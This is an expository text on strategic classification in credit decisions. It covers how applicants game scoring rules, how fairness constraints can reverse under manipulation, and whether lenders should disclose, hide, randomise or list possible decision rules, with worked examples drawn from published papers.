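### Groups that pay different prices

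*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) drops the assumption that everyone faces the same costs. In its model, any given change costs a member of group B at least as much as it costs a member of group A. The cost includes money, time, access to information and how hard a given expense is to bear. The trainer must apply one rule to both groups, because trainers can seldom treat people differently by group.

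Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and applicants would repay a loan if and only if their true score is 60 or more. A loan is worth £1,000 to any applicant. A point of cosmetic improvement costs £50 in group A and £100 in group B, so members of A will buy up to 20 points and members of B up to 10.

| Announced cut-off | Lowest true score approved in A | Lowest true score approved in B | Mistakes |
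|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 | Approves A's members from 50 to 60 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | Approves A's members from 55 to 60, rejects B's from 60 to 65 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | Rejects B's members from 60 to 70 |

Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. However the trainer weighs bad loans against missed good ones, its best cut-off lies between the one that sorts group A perfectly and the one that sorts group B perfectly. The trainer therefore errs only by approving unqualified members of A and rejecting qualified members of B. The same holds for several features if costs are linear.

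In the example, if the groups are the same size and their scores are evenly spread, every cut-off from 70 to 80 produces the same number of mistakes, so the trainer's choice only affects who bears them. A lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, so it would prefer 80, and qualified members of B would then bear all the mistakes.

A trainer that pays part of group B's costs to help its members can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Hu and colleagues give an example with scores from 0 to 1, where the true standard is 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B. Without a subsidy, the trainer's best cut-off is about 0.40, which classifies every member of B correctly but accepts some unqualified members of A. With a subsidy, the trainer does best by paying 44 per cent of B's costs and raising the cut-off to about 0.55. It then rejects some qualified members of B, and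 those it accepts pay more than before, even after the subsidy, because the cut-off is higher. Members of A also lose, and only the trainer gains. A trainer can avoid this outcome by keeping its old cut-off when it introduces the subsidy.

### What good borrowers spend

A stricter cut-off also costs good borrowers money, as in the earlier example where the trainer raised it from 560 to 600. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who would repay must bear to qualify.

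Milli and colleagues assume that applicants can lower their scores for free but pay more the further they raise them. They prove that an institution can then improve on the accuracy of the naive cut-off only by raising the cut-off, which always increases the burden. The difference in burden between the groups also grows. If good borrowers in both groups have the same true scores but every change costs group B κ times as much, the difference is κ − 1 times group A's burden. With κ = 2 and an average burden of £300 in group A, good borrowers in group B face an average of £600. The difference also grows if the costs are equal but group B's good borrowers start with lower scores.

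The second pattern appears in 301,536 credit scores from 2003. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, and the difference in burden widened as the cut-off rose, however hard Milli and colleagues assumed it was to raise a score by a point. They had to assume this difficulty because the dataset does not record what anyone did to raise a score, so the study is good evidence about borrowers' starting scores but not about their behaviour.

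They advise choosing a cut-off between the naive one and the most accurate one, depending on what is at stake. After a disaster, for example, a very strict rule for granting aid puts a heavy burden on people in need, while a naive rule lets false claims use up the relief.

### How a constraint can widen the gap

Ordinary fairness constraints do not necessarily repair this damage for groups that find it harder to change their features, according to *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022). Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, found that even when changing features is equally hard for everyone, there can be a fairness reversal, where the constrained model has a larger fairness gap than the unconstrained one.

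Suppose groups A and B are the same size and their true scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10. The mean is 60 in A and 50 in B, and again the applicants who would repay are those with true scores of 60 or more. A trainer without a constraint sets the cut-off at 60 and approves 50 per cent of A and 16 per cent of B, a parity gap of 34 points. A trainer that must keep the gap to 14 points raises the cut-off to 70 and approves 16 per cent of A and 2 per cent of B.

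If every applicant can now add up to 15 points, anyone with a true score of at least 45 can reach 60, and anyone with at least 55 can reach 70. The two models therefore make the same decisions as cut-offs of 45 and 55 would on true scores, so these are their effective cut-offs.

| Points everyone can add | Effective cut-off, no constraint | Approved in A and B | Gap | Effective cut-off, constraint | Approved in A and B | Gap |
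|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50%, 16% | 0.34 | 70 | 16%, 2% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 55 | 69%, 31% | 0.38 | 65 | 31%, 7% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 50 | 84%, 50% | 0.34 | 60 | 50%, 16% | 0.34 |
| 15 | 45 | 93%, 69% | 0.24 | 55 | 69%, 31% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 40 | 98%, 84% | 0.14 | 50 | 84%, 50% | 0.34 |

The order flips at exactly 10 points. At an effective cut-off of t, the gap is

Φ((60 − t)/10) − Φ((50 − t)/10),

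where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This gap is largest at t = 55, halfway between the two means, and it shrinks at the same rate on either side. If everyone can add m points, the effective cut-offs are 60 − m and 70 − m, and the model whose effective cut-off is closer to 55 has the larger gap. The constrained model is closer when |15 − m| is less than |5 − m|, which is true for every m above 10. With very large budgets nearly everyone gets a loan under either model, and both gaps fade to nothing.

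This happens because of how the constraint closed the gap. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 excluded 34 per cent of group A but only 14 per cent of group B, which had few members in that range. Of all the rejected applicants, the people it excluded also need the fewest extra points to get back in.

Applicants' responses also reverse which model is more accurate. Before anyone responds, the unconstrained model makes no mistakes in this example and the constrained one misjudges 24 per cent of applicants. When everyone can add 15 points, the unconstrained model misjudges 48 per cent and the constrained one 17 per cent. A lender that watched only its losses would be pleased with the constrained model and have no reason to suspect that the gap had nearly tripled.

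### When reversal occurs

Estornell and colleagues prove a general result for models that use a single score. It covers gaps in approval rates, in true-positive rates and in false-positive rates (the share of people who would default whom the model approves). The conditions are as follows:

- A change costs more the further it moves the score, and all applicants have the same costs and the same budget, meaning the most they will spend on a change.
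- As the cut-off rises, the error rate first falls and then rises, while the gap first rises and then falls.
- The unconstrained cut-off is the most accurate one, and the constrained cut-off strikes the best balance between accuracy and the gap for some fixed weight on each.

Under these conditions, the constrained model is less fair than the unconstrained one over some range of budgets if and only if it has the higher cut-off.

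The proof rests on how manipulation changes the effective cut-off, meaning the cut-off on applicants' true scores. Manipulation only turns rejections into approvals, and if one applicant can reach the model's cut-off, so can everyone with a higher true score. The effective cut-off is therefore lower than the one the model sets, and it falls further as the manipulation budget grows. If one model's cut-off starts higher than another's, its effective cut-off stays at least as high. When the budget is large enough to bring the constrained model's effective cut-off down to the point where the gap peaks, the unconstrained model's effective cut-off has already fallen below that point, so its gap is smaller.

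For the converse, suppose the constrained cut-off is the lower of the two. It cannot lie between the peak of the gap and the unconstrained cut-off, because raising it would then improve both accuracy and fairness, and the trainer would already have done so. It must therefore lie below the peak, where any manipulation shrinks the constrained model's gap. The unconstrained model's effective cut-off starts higher and never drops below the constrained model's.

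The example also has a constrained cut-off of this kind, at 40. It gives the same 14-point gap as a cut-off of 70, because both are 15 points from the peak. It approves 98 per cent of A and 84 per cent of B, and if everyone adds 15 points, the gap drops below 1 point. But before any response, it misclassifies 58 per cent of applicants, compared with 24 per cent at 70, so a trainer that cares about accuracy picks 70. Estornell and colleagues show that this choice is typical when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the unconstrained cut-off. Rejecting those borderline applicants then shrinks the gap with the least loss of accuracy.

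The gap has a single peak if the advantaged group's share of applicants at each score crosses a fixed level only once, which is certain if that share always rises with the score. For true-positive and false-positive rates, the proof also assumes that group membership doesn't help predict repayment once the score is known. *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023), a later version, shows that if a tie counts as a reversal, a higher cut-off is enough to cause one at some budget, even without the conditions on the shape of error and gap. Those conditions matter only for the converse, that a reversal implies a higher cut-off.

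### Evidence from benchmark datasets

The 2021 experiments used three datasets: criminal defendants and whether they reoffended, law students and whether they passed the bar exam, and communities and whether they had high crime rates. For single features, such as a student's entrance test score, the constrained cut-off was nearly always higher than the unconstrained one. In most of the exceptions, the gap was negligible at any cut-off or the unconstrained cut-off was below the peak.

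Estornell and colleagues then trained logistic regressions, support vector machines and neural networks on several features at once. They imposed the constraint with the method of Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, and also with GerryFair. Reversal was common for law students and communities in every combination they tried, but infrequent for defendants. They attributed this difference partly to the fact that the features that best predicted reoffending were less strongly linked to race than the best predictors in the other two datasets.

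The 2023 paper used five datasets, keeping those on law students and communities and adding others on working adults, school pupils and credit applicants. It also added a fourth type of model, based on decision trees, and a third fairness method, which adjusts a finished model's predictions. It describes reversals as "quite common" but not universal, and gives no overall rate. They were most frequent when the trainer gave fairness only a moderate weight. They were even larger when the model used group membership and applicants could lie about it.

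Three models with two features each show how a constraint can work.

| Favourable prediction | Approved without a constraint | Approved with a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Men 63%, women 45% | Men 42%, women 39% |
| Low-crime community | White 84%, non-White 26% | White 62%, non-White 23% |
| Passes the bar exam | White 64%, non-White 35% | White 62%, non-White 51% |

The income model cut the gap from 18 points to 3 by rejecting more men and more women. The community model also approved fewer people in both groups. Among these selective models, Estornell and colleagues found reversal, where the constrained model becomes less fair than the unconstrained one once applicants respond. The bar exam model closed most of its gap by approving more non-White students, and it stayed fairer than the unconstrained model over a wide range of budgets.

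The applicants' responses in all these experiments are computed, not observed. The main tests measured how hard a change was by the distance between the old and new features, with the same formula for everyone. The experiments show that reversal can happen with ordinary data and an ordinary learning method. They cannot show how many points real loan applicants would add, so they cannot show whether a real lender is in the range where reversal happens.

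### Models with several features

With several features there is no single cut-off to compare. Estornell and colleagues call a constrained model more selective if it approves only some of the people the unconstrained model approves, and no one else. Their 2021 paper proves that, if the unconstrained model had a large enough gap to begin with, some way of assigning costs makes the constrained model less fair than the unconstrained one. The paper also gives a case with linear models in which the cost is simply the distance moved, which shows that the result does not depend on unusual costs.

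The 2023 paper has a stronger result, which assumes, as Milli and colleagues do, that it costs applicants more to look more likely to repay. An applicant who wants a loan then copies the least promising profile that the model still approves, since that is the cheapest. Any model, however complicated, therefore acts like a cut-off on the true chance of repaying, and the argument for one score applies again. A more selective model always produces a reversal at some budget.

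Real models are seldom selective in this strict sense. The constrained income model, for instance, approved a few people whom the unconstrained one had rejected. The experiments suggest that the overall direction of the change matters more than strict selectivity, because reversals became more common as new rejections came to outnumber new approvals.

### Unequal budgets, partial knowledge and real improvement

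The theorem assumes that everyone has the same budget, which Hu and colleagues reject. In the worked example, suppose members of group A can add up to a points and members of group B up to b. If b is less than a + 10, the order flips when the average of a and b is above 10. But unequal budgets can do more harm than the reversal. If members of A can add 15 points and members of B none, the gap is 77 points without the constraint and 67 with it. The constraint still helps a little, but the gap is far larger than the 14 points the trainer promised.

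The theorem also assumes that every applicant knows the rule and responds to it as well as possible. Milli and colleagues doubt that people do this, and point out that knowledge of a rule tends to spread over time. They mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups for gaming Amazon's book recommendations. In the example, if only half of each group knows enough to add 15 points, the gap is 29 points without the constraint and 26 with it. Once about 59 per cent respond, the gap is larger with the constraint than without it. A model could therefore pass a fairness test in its first months and fail it later without being changed. The trainer has some control over what applicants know. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) finds that disparities are often smallest at intermediate levels of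 transparency. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies.

Applicants can also respond without studying the rule, by imitating people whom the model has already accepted. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) points out that trainers encourage this when they promise individual fairness, under which similar people get similar decisions. Imitation violates the theorem's requirement that applicants respond independently of one another.

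The last assumption is that nothing applicants change makes them better borrowers. Podimata separates causal features, which affect the outcome when a person changes them, from proxy features, which are only correlated with it. Opening an extra credit card to look creditworthy changes a proxy, while clearing a debt may change the applicant's real risk. An applicant's file can contain both kinds of feature, and the trainer often doesn't know which is which.

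The parity gap does not depend on repayment, so the figures in the example stay the same if all 15 points are real improvement. Everyone who reaches either cut-off would now repay, so neither model makes a mistake. But the lower cut-off turns 53 per cent of group B into good borrowers, compared with 15 per cent for the higher one. The constrained model therefore has a larger gap and fewer good customers, and its extra strictness no longer prevents any bad loans. True-positive and false-positive rates depend on who would repay, so real improvement changes them and the theorem no longer covers them.

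A fairness constraint does not necessarily encourage applicants to improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) compares firms that anticipate applicants' responses with firms that do not. When firms that did not anticipate responses imposed fairness, unqualified applicants' incentives stayed largely the same. Hu and colleagues add that unequal access is still a problem, and perhaps a worse one, when applicants really improve rather than game the system. If only group A can afford a course that makes people better borrowers, the resulting gap between groups will look justified.

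### A check before deployment

A trainer can look for these problems before it releases a model, using a set of past applicants that it kept out of training. It first chooses several plausible responses, each with a budget for every group, a list of features that people can change and a share of people who will try. For each response, it lets every rejected applicant who tries make the cheapest change that would win approval, provided the change is within her budget. It then recomputes the gap and the error rate, for an unconstrained model as well as the constrained one. For the worked example, the gaps in percentage points are:

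| Response | No constraint (cut-off 60) | Constraint met by approving fewer (70) | Constraint met by approving more (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 14 | 14 |
| Everyone adds up to 15 points | 24 | 38 | 1 |
| Half of each group adds up to 15 | 29 | 26 | 7 |
| A adds up to 20, B up to 10 | 48 | 68 | 2 |
| A adds up to 15, B none | 77 | 67 | 16 |

An ordinary fairness test covers only the top row, where the two constrained models look equally fair. The trainer should check the other rows for the size of the gap as well as for reversals, since the bottom row has no reversal but has some of the worst gaps. The trainer should also report how much good borrowers would have to spend in each case, because two rules with the same gap can require very different spending.

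The budgets are the hardest part to estimate. A lender could check the documents of a random sample of applicants to see how many points false entries add in each group. If it has scores from before and after a past change to the rule, comparing them also helps. When there is little evidence, using a wide range of budgets is safer than a single guess.

If the results are bad, the trainer can drop the features that are easiest to fake or verify them more often. In the example, if checks limited everyone to fewer than 10 extra points, the constrained model would again have the smaller gap. The trainer could also choose a less selective model and accept more bad loans, although a cut-off as low as 40 would ruin most lenders.

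Another option is to impose the constraint on the decisions made after applicants respond. If the trainer is sure that everyone will add 15 points, it can announce a cut-off of 85, which has the same effect as a cut-off of 70 when nobody responds, and gives a gap of 14 points. This works badly if the guess is wrong. If applicants add only 5 points, the model approves about 2 per cent of A and almost nobody in B. If they add 30, the gap is 38 points. Even the firms in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* that anticipated responses met an equal-opportunity constraint only weakly, because the results of manipulation were uncertain. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) instead allows for unequal budgets by giving each group its own cost function, and tries to minimise the error in the group with the highest error.

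A lender that licenses the model can ask the trainer for the whole table, and can watch for applicants responding to the model once it is in use. Applicants who adjust their files only need to clear the cut-off, so an unusual cluster of scores just above it suggests that people have learned the rule. If most of the applicants in the cluster belong to one group, the lender should recompute the gap with a larger budget for that group.

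## Deciding how much of the decision rule to disclose

Applicants can gather just above a cut-off only if they know roughly where it is, so a trainer may want to hide the rule. But hiding it misleads honest applicants about what to change, and rejected applicants can't contest a rule they have never seen. A trainer also has intermediate options, such as naming the features it uses without giving their weights, publishing several possible rules without saying which one applies, or publishing a rule that includes a lottery.

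### Publishing the whole rule

A trainer that publishes its rule knows what applicants know, so it can predict their responses and adjust the cut-off accordingly. Applicants learn whether the loan is within reach and the least it would cost them to qualify. Good borrowers lose out if they must pay for cosmetic changes, especially in groups for whom changes cost more. Publishing a fairness constraint can also lead to a fairness reversal. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a paper on ride-hailing, cites a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that disclosing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users.

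Publishing the decision rule does more good when applicants respond by becoming better borrowers. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) proves that no group's true quality falls if everyone sees the full rule and the rule weights each feature by its real effect. A bank that mainly wants accuracy but would also like better applicants therefore has its own reason to publish.

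Publishing the fairness constraint is a separate decision, and it can affect applicants' behaviour only if some of the decision rule is hidden. An applicant's best response depends on the rule she faces, so once she knows the whole rule, the constraint behind it gives her nothing more to exploit.

### Keeping the rule secret

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that trains its model to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. Applicants guess the rule from past decisions and respond to their guess. The "price of opacity" is

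err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the real rule, f̂ is the applicants' guess, and err is the firm's error rate when it applies the first rule and applicants respond to the second.

A small error in guessing a secret cut-off can mislead many people. In the earlier example, everyone with a true score of 560 or more would repay, applicants can add up to 40 points, and the trainer sets the cut-off at 600. If applicants believe the cut-off is 590, good borrowers with true scores from 560 to 590 raise their scores to 590 and are refused. Those between 590 and 600 think they already qualify, do nothing, and are refused too. The 10-point error therefore denies loans to everyone in a 40-point range. If applicants had guessed 610 instead, only those between 560 and 570 would have missed out, because they would have thought the loan was not worth the effort.

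Ghalme and colleagues show that keeping the rule secret changes results only by rejecting people who would have been approved if it were published. These rejections can help the firm if those people would have defaulted, but they can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes. Secrecy is therefore certain to increase the error rate, meaning the "price of opacity" is positive, when the share of applicants affected is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

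It can also be negative. If the trainer had ignored gaming and set the cut-off at 560, publishing it would let in everyone with a true score of 520 or more. If the cut-off stayed secret and applicants guessed 540, the trainer would approve exactly the people who would repay. Secrecy can protect a trainer that did not plan for gaming, as long as applicants keep guessing too low.

They may not stay wrong for long. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that asked people to donate their data to reverse-engineer the credit agency SCHUFA's score. A rule that keeps changing is harder to learn, but hiding it can also hurt the decision-maker. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules because they cannot see the current one. Hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's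 mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means old rules keep more weight. At γ = 0.9, the bound is ten times as high. This is a worst case, and the harm to an ordinary lender might be much smaller.

Ghalme and colleagues also tested secrecy on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper. When applicants had seen few past decisions, secrecy lowered the firm's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and the firm wrongly refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the published rule would have approved. Accuracy was still about 4 points lower when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. The researchers computed the applicants' responses, and "qualified" means Prosper had given the person a good risk score, so the figures do not measure how many loans people would have repaid.

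The platform's social network made it possible to follow individual cases. One woman would have been approved on her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion from their files, changed her own, and was refused as a result.

### Groups that learn different things

Bechavod and colleagues model two groups who learn about a secret rule from their own members. Suppose three features affect an applicant's true quality, with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Group 1 can learn only about the first and third, and group 2 only about the second and third. If the trainer uses the true weights, the two groups' improvements add up to 1.11. A trainer that wants the most improvement would use equal weights instead, which raises the total to 1.15 but makes the scores less accurate. The least important feature gets extra weight because it is the only one both groups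 can learn about.

Even a trainer with this benevolent aim can leave one group worse off than before. This can happen only if the groups differ in how their features move together when people change them, and not if one group needs a fixed multiple of the other's effort for every change. Unequal improvement is much more common. In Taiwanese credit-card data, the gap in improvement was 0.34 between people aged 25 or under and older people, but only 0.05 between two education levels. The researchers had to guess who learns from whom, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

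Narrowing the gap between groups can leave both worse off. Avasarala and colleagues give every applicant a blurred copy of the decision rule, and one group can change its features more easily than the other. In one of their illustrations, applicants treat the copy as the true rule. By the paper's formulas, a perfectly clear copy gives the first group an average net gain of 0.375 and the other group 0.167. With enough blur, each group's gain falls to 0.034. The first group loses more because it makes larger changes, so it wastes more effort when it changes the wrong features. A regulator that looked only at the gap would prefer the blurred copy, although both groups are far better off with the clear one.

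### Publishing a list of possible constraints

Lv and colleagues designed their list of possible constraints to combine the benefits of secrecy and disclosure. The four options are no constraint, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity (equal repayment rates among the people approved), and the one in force stays secret. The process then runs in rounds.

1. The applicant starts with a belief about each entry, for example 25 per cent each.
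2. She picks the change to her file that gives the best expected chance of approval, averaged over her beliefs, after subtracting its cost.
3. She submits the file and learns whether she is approved.
4. She multiplies her belief in each entry by P^η, where P is the probability of that result if the entry were in force and η sets how fast she learns. She then rescales the beliefs to add up to 100 per cent.
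5. She returns to step 2 with her new beliefs.

The table shows what she would learn from being refused, with invented probabilities.

| Constraint | Starting belief | Chance of refusal | Belief after 1 refusal, η = 1 | Belief after 40 refusals, η = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| Demographic parity | 25% | 70% | 35% | 26% |
| Predictive parity | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
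| Equalized odds | 25% | 60% | 30% | 26% |

Lv and colleagues tested the design on credit-card defaults, census incomes, diabetes records and simulated mobile payments. They compared it with full disclosure and with secrecy, using the same linear classifier and cost formula, for up to 40 rounds. On all four datasets, they report that the design had a smaller parity gap than full disclosure and approved qualified people at the same rate or, often, a higher one.

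The reported learning rate is inconsistent with the paper's results. The main experiments use η = 0.002, and the last column of the table shows that an applicant learns little at that rate. Yet the paper reports that beliefs quickly converge on the true constraint. Its formula could not produce this in 40 rounds with any realistic difference between the entries, so either the experiments used a different update or the applicants hardly learned.

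The separate tests with faster learning are more informative, and they show that learning helped qualified applicants but widened the parity gap. At η = 0.01, the gap rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty, while the measure of qualified people approved rose from 0.545 to 0.573. At η = 0.5, the gap rose from 0.182 to 0.196 and the approval measure from 0.561 to 0.597. The paper also proves that applicants eventually learn the true constraint and then behave as they would if it were public. The design therefore seems to delay a fairness reversal but may not prevent one.

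### Does secrecy always lower welfare?

The case for the list rests partly on a theorem that hiding the constraint always reduces welfare, which Lv and colleagues define as the number of qualified people approved. In the proof, the advantaged group A has a higher cut-off than the disadvantaged group B. When the cut-offs are secret, everyone aims for a value in between. Members of A fall short of their cut-off and are refused. Members of B exceed theirs and pass, but the proof counts them as wrongly refused too.

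Correcting this can reverse the result. Suppose the cut-offs are 70 for A and 50 for B, and that applicants who don't know them aim for 60. The proof assumes that everyone reaches the score she aims for and that effort can bring real improvement. Let 90 per cent of people who reach 70 be qualified, 70 per cent of those who reach 60, and 50 per cent of those who reach 50. With 100 people in A and 900 in B, 90 + 450 = 540 qualified people are approved under disclosure. Under secrecy, nobody in A is approved, but 630 qualified people in B are. With 500 people in each group, the totals are 700 under disclosure and 350 under secrecy. Secrecy may well lower welfare in most real populations, as the Prosper results suggest, but the theorem doesn't establish that it always does.

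### Loans that people seek only once

Few people apply for the same loan 40 times. Repeated applications can also hurt an applicant's credit record, since the number of credit enquiries was one of the six features in the Prosper study. Borrowers could learn from one another's results, but then people with few contacts would again learn the least. Learning over many rounds is more practical for online marketplace sellers or freelancers who bid for work every week than for someone buying a house.

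Two other designs need only one round. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) lets the trainer publish a set of possible rules that must include the real one. In one of its examples, rescaled here, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200, only people with 190 or more are qualified, and people will cosmetically raise their scores by up to 100 points to be approved. If the trainer publishes the exact cut-off, the best choice is 200. Everyone who starts with at least 100 can reach it, so only 55 per cent of decisions are correct.

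Now suppose the trainer keeps the cut-off at 200 but announces that it is either 180 or 200, and applicants think 180 is nine times as likely. Unqualified people with scores between 90 and 180 pay to reach 180 and are refused. Those between 180 and 190 don't pay for more points, because a slightly better chance of acceptance isn't worth the cost of reaching 200. Qualified people with scores below 200 pay to reach it so that they are certain to be accepted. Every decision is correct, but 45 per cent of applicants have paid for an average of 45 points and got nothing. The announcement was true, but it worked because applicants thought the cut-off was probably 180. Once they find out that it is 200, accuracy falls back to 55 per cent.

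*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes more cautious applicants, who make a change only if it would satisfy every rule on the announced list. For example, a firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who are good at both need little preparation, while others may find preparing for both too much work. Decisions are generally most accurate when the list includes more than one rule but not every possible rule. If the rule actually used stays the same, adding others to the list never makes it easier for qualified people to be sure of approval.

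If the trainer can write any list, it can publish its real rule alongside the exact opposite, so that the list is truthful but applicants learn nothing from it. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore let a regulator limit the number of entries or how much they may differ, and any lender that publishes a list should face such a limit.

### Drawing the cut-off at random

Individual fairness requires treating similar people alike, which a fixed cut-off can't do. With a published cut-off of 600, an applicant with a true score of 560 pays £1,000 to gain 40 points and gets the loan. An applicant with a true score of 559 would have to pay £1,025 for a loan worth £1,000 to her, so she pays nothing and is refused. Two applicants on either side of the 560 threshold get different decisions, and their spending differs by about £1,000, however close their true scores are. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual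 Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that every useful fixed cut-off has this problem, provided that differences between applicants' features show up in their scores.

Their remedy is to draw the cut-off at random and limit how much probability any narrow range can receive. The trainer divides the possible cut-offs into K bands and solves

minimise Σ Aₖpₖ subject to Σ wpₖ = 1 and 0 ≤ pₖ ≤ L,

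where pₖ is the probability density in band k, w is the width of a band, and Aₖ is the error rate added up over the cut-offs in the band. L is the fairness limit. When the score itself is the only feature, L is also the most by which the chance of approval can differ between two people one point apart. Both the objective and the limits are linear in the pₖ, so standard linear-programming software can find the best lottery.

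Suppose 2,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 500 to 700, and the other facts are as before.

| Cut-off drawn from | Average mistakes | Probability if each band can have at most 40% | Probability if each band can have at most 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580–590 | 150 | 0% | 25% |
| 590–600 | 50 | 40% | 25% |
| 600–610 | 50 | 40% | 25% |
| 610–620 | 150 | 20% | 25% |
| Expected mistakes | | 70 | 100 |

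The solution first fills the bands that produce the fewest mistakes. The two outer bands tie, and a lender that fears defaults would choose the higher one. With the stricter limit, the applicant with 560 has a 50 per cent chance of a loan and the applicant with 559 has a 47.5 per cent chance. Their expected spending is £375 and about £362, respectively. Using the lottery to treat these two applicants similarly causes 100 mistakes, whereas the fixed cut-off made none in this example.

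In the paper's experiments, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the data. On 5,000 simulated credit scores, the largest difference in approval chances per unit of difference between applicants fell from 4.42 to 0.10, while F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On 18,692 law-school records, F1 fell from 0.680 to 0.587 at the loosest limit tested and to 0.545 at the strictest. The lottery did not narrow the parity gap between groups on the credit data, which stayed at about 0.35. Zuo and Khalili can add a parity constraint, but with a separate lottery for each group, which many lenders could not use.

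Their calculations also assume that the lender draws each applicant's cut-off and tells her what it is before she changes her file. If the lender drew it afterwards, she would have to decide how much to spend without knowing the cut-off, and the figures above would not apply.

### Copying people who were accepted

Applicants can also learn about the rule from accepted applications. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, each applicant sees some of the accepted people near her, chooses the one most worth imitating, and changes her application enough to count as similar. She changes nothing if she can't see any accepted people. In simulations, imitation got more rejected applicants approved than independent responses did, and its advantage grew as the definition of "similar" became looser.

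Models trained to expect independent responses typically lost 2 to 4 per cent of their accuracy when applicants imitated one another. The paper proposes simulating imitation during training, randomly replacing 20 per cent of the accepted people whom applicants can see so that the model doesn't depend on who can see whom. On simulated mobile payments, accuracy under imitation was 86 per cent with this method and 76 per cent with the standard one. A trainer that relies on secrecy should also test its model under imitation, since accepted applicants can reveal a hidden rule by showing their files to friends. A lottery would make those files less informative, because some people would be accepted only by chance.

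### The right to know and the fairness of a lottery

Many people would reject this whole comparison because they believe applicants have a right to know the rules that govern them, whatever that does to accuracy. Legal rights to an explanation cover part of this claim, but the moral argument is broader. A person can't plan her finances around a secret rule or show that a lender applied it wrongly. The usual objection is that publishing the rule helps people cheat, which is a strong objection for features that are easy to fake but a weak one for features a lender can verify, such as a record of missed payments. The risk of cheating is also at least as good a reason to check documents as it is to keep the rule secret.

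The right to know also counts against lists designed to mislead. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, the trainer gains because applicants waste their money. That would be hard to justify to the applicants, even though the announcement was entirely true.

A lender that uses a lottery can satisfy the right to know by publishing the odds. The lottery is harder to defend to an applicant who loses, because she can point to someone with the same file who got the loan, and telling her she was unlucky gives her nothing to correct. Supporters can answer that a fixed cut-off also refuses people over a single point, which may result from an error in the file, and that a lender using a lottery at least admits how little separates the applicants it accepts from those it refuses.

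This answer works only if the lender can't tell the applicants apart. In the example, everyone with a true score of 570 would repay, yet the stricter lottery refuses a quarter of them. If the chance of repayment rises slowly with the score, as it usually does, people just above and just below a cut-off are nearly equal risks, and a narrow lottery is easier to justify. The lender must also fix each applicant's draw for some period. Otherwise a person with a 50 per cent chance could apply five times and have a 97 per cent chance of at least one approval. Someone outside the lender also needs to be able to check the draw, or the lender could attribute any refusal to bad luck.

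### When each option makes sense

| Option | Who tends to gain | Who tends to lose | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Applicants who can afford the changes; a trainer that plans for them | Good borrowers who must pay to qualify, above all in high-cost groups | The lender can verify the features, or changing them makes people better borrowers |
| Secrecy | A trainer that did not plan for gaming; well-connected applicants | Qualified people with few contacts; anyone who wants to contest a refusal | Faking is cheap, checking is impractical, and a wrong refusal does little harm, as with a spam filter |
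| A list of possible rules | The trainer; applicants who already satisfy every entry | People who prepare for the wrong entry | Applicants return often and learn at similar speeds, and a regulator limits the list |
| A lottery | People just below the old line | People just above it; the lender | The score cannot separate the people in the lottery, and outsiders can check a single binding draw |

For most loans, the conditions favour publishing the rule and spending money on verification, because a refusal does serious harm, people apply too rarely to learn the rule by trial and error, and lenders can check many of the features that matter. If a few features are easy to fake and impossible to check, dropping them from the model is usually better than hiding the whole rule to stop people from faking them.

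## Explaining decisions to people who may contest them

An applicant who has the lender's full rule can check a refusal herself. If the lender keeps the rule private, she has only the explanation it gives her. That explanation can be entirely true and still leave out the part of the rule she would have challenged.

### Two true reasons for one refusal

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features,

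score = 4 × income in thousands of pounds + 20 × years at current address,

and lends to anyone who reaches 200. An applicant earns £30,000 and has lived at her address for two years. She scores 160, and the lender refuses her.

The lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £40,000, or that she would have got it with four years at her address. Both statements are correct, because either change adds the missing 40 points, but they give different reasons for the refusal. Few people would dispute that a lender may consider income. A rule that rewards staying in one place is easier to challenge, because it counts against recent immigrants whatever their finances. A lender that wants to avoid a complaint will therefore give her the explanation about income.

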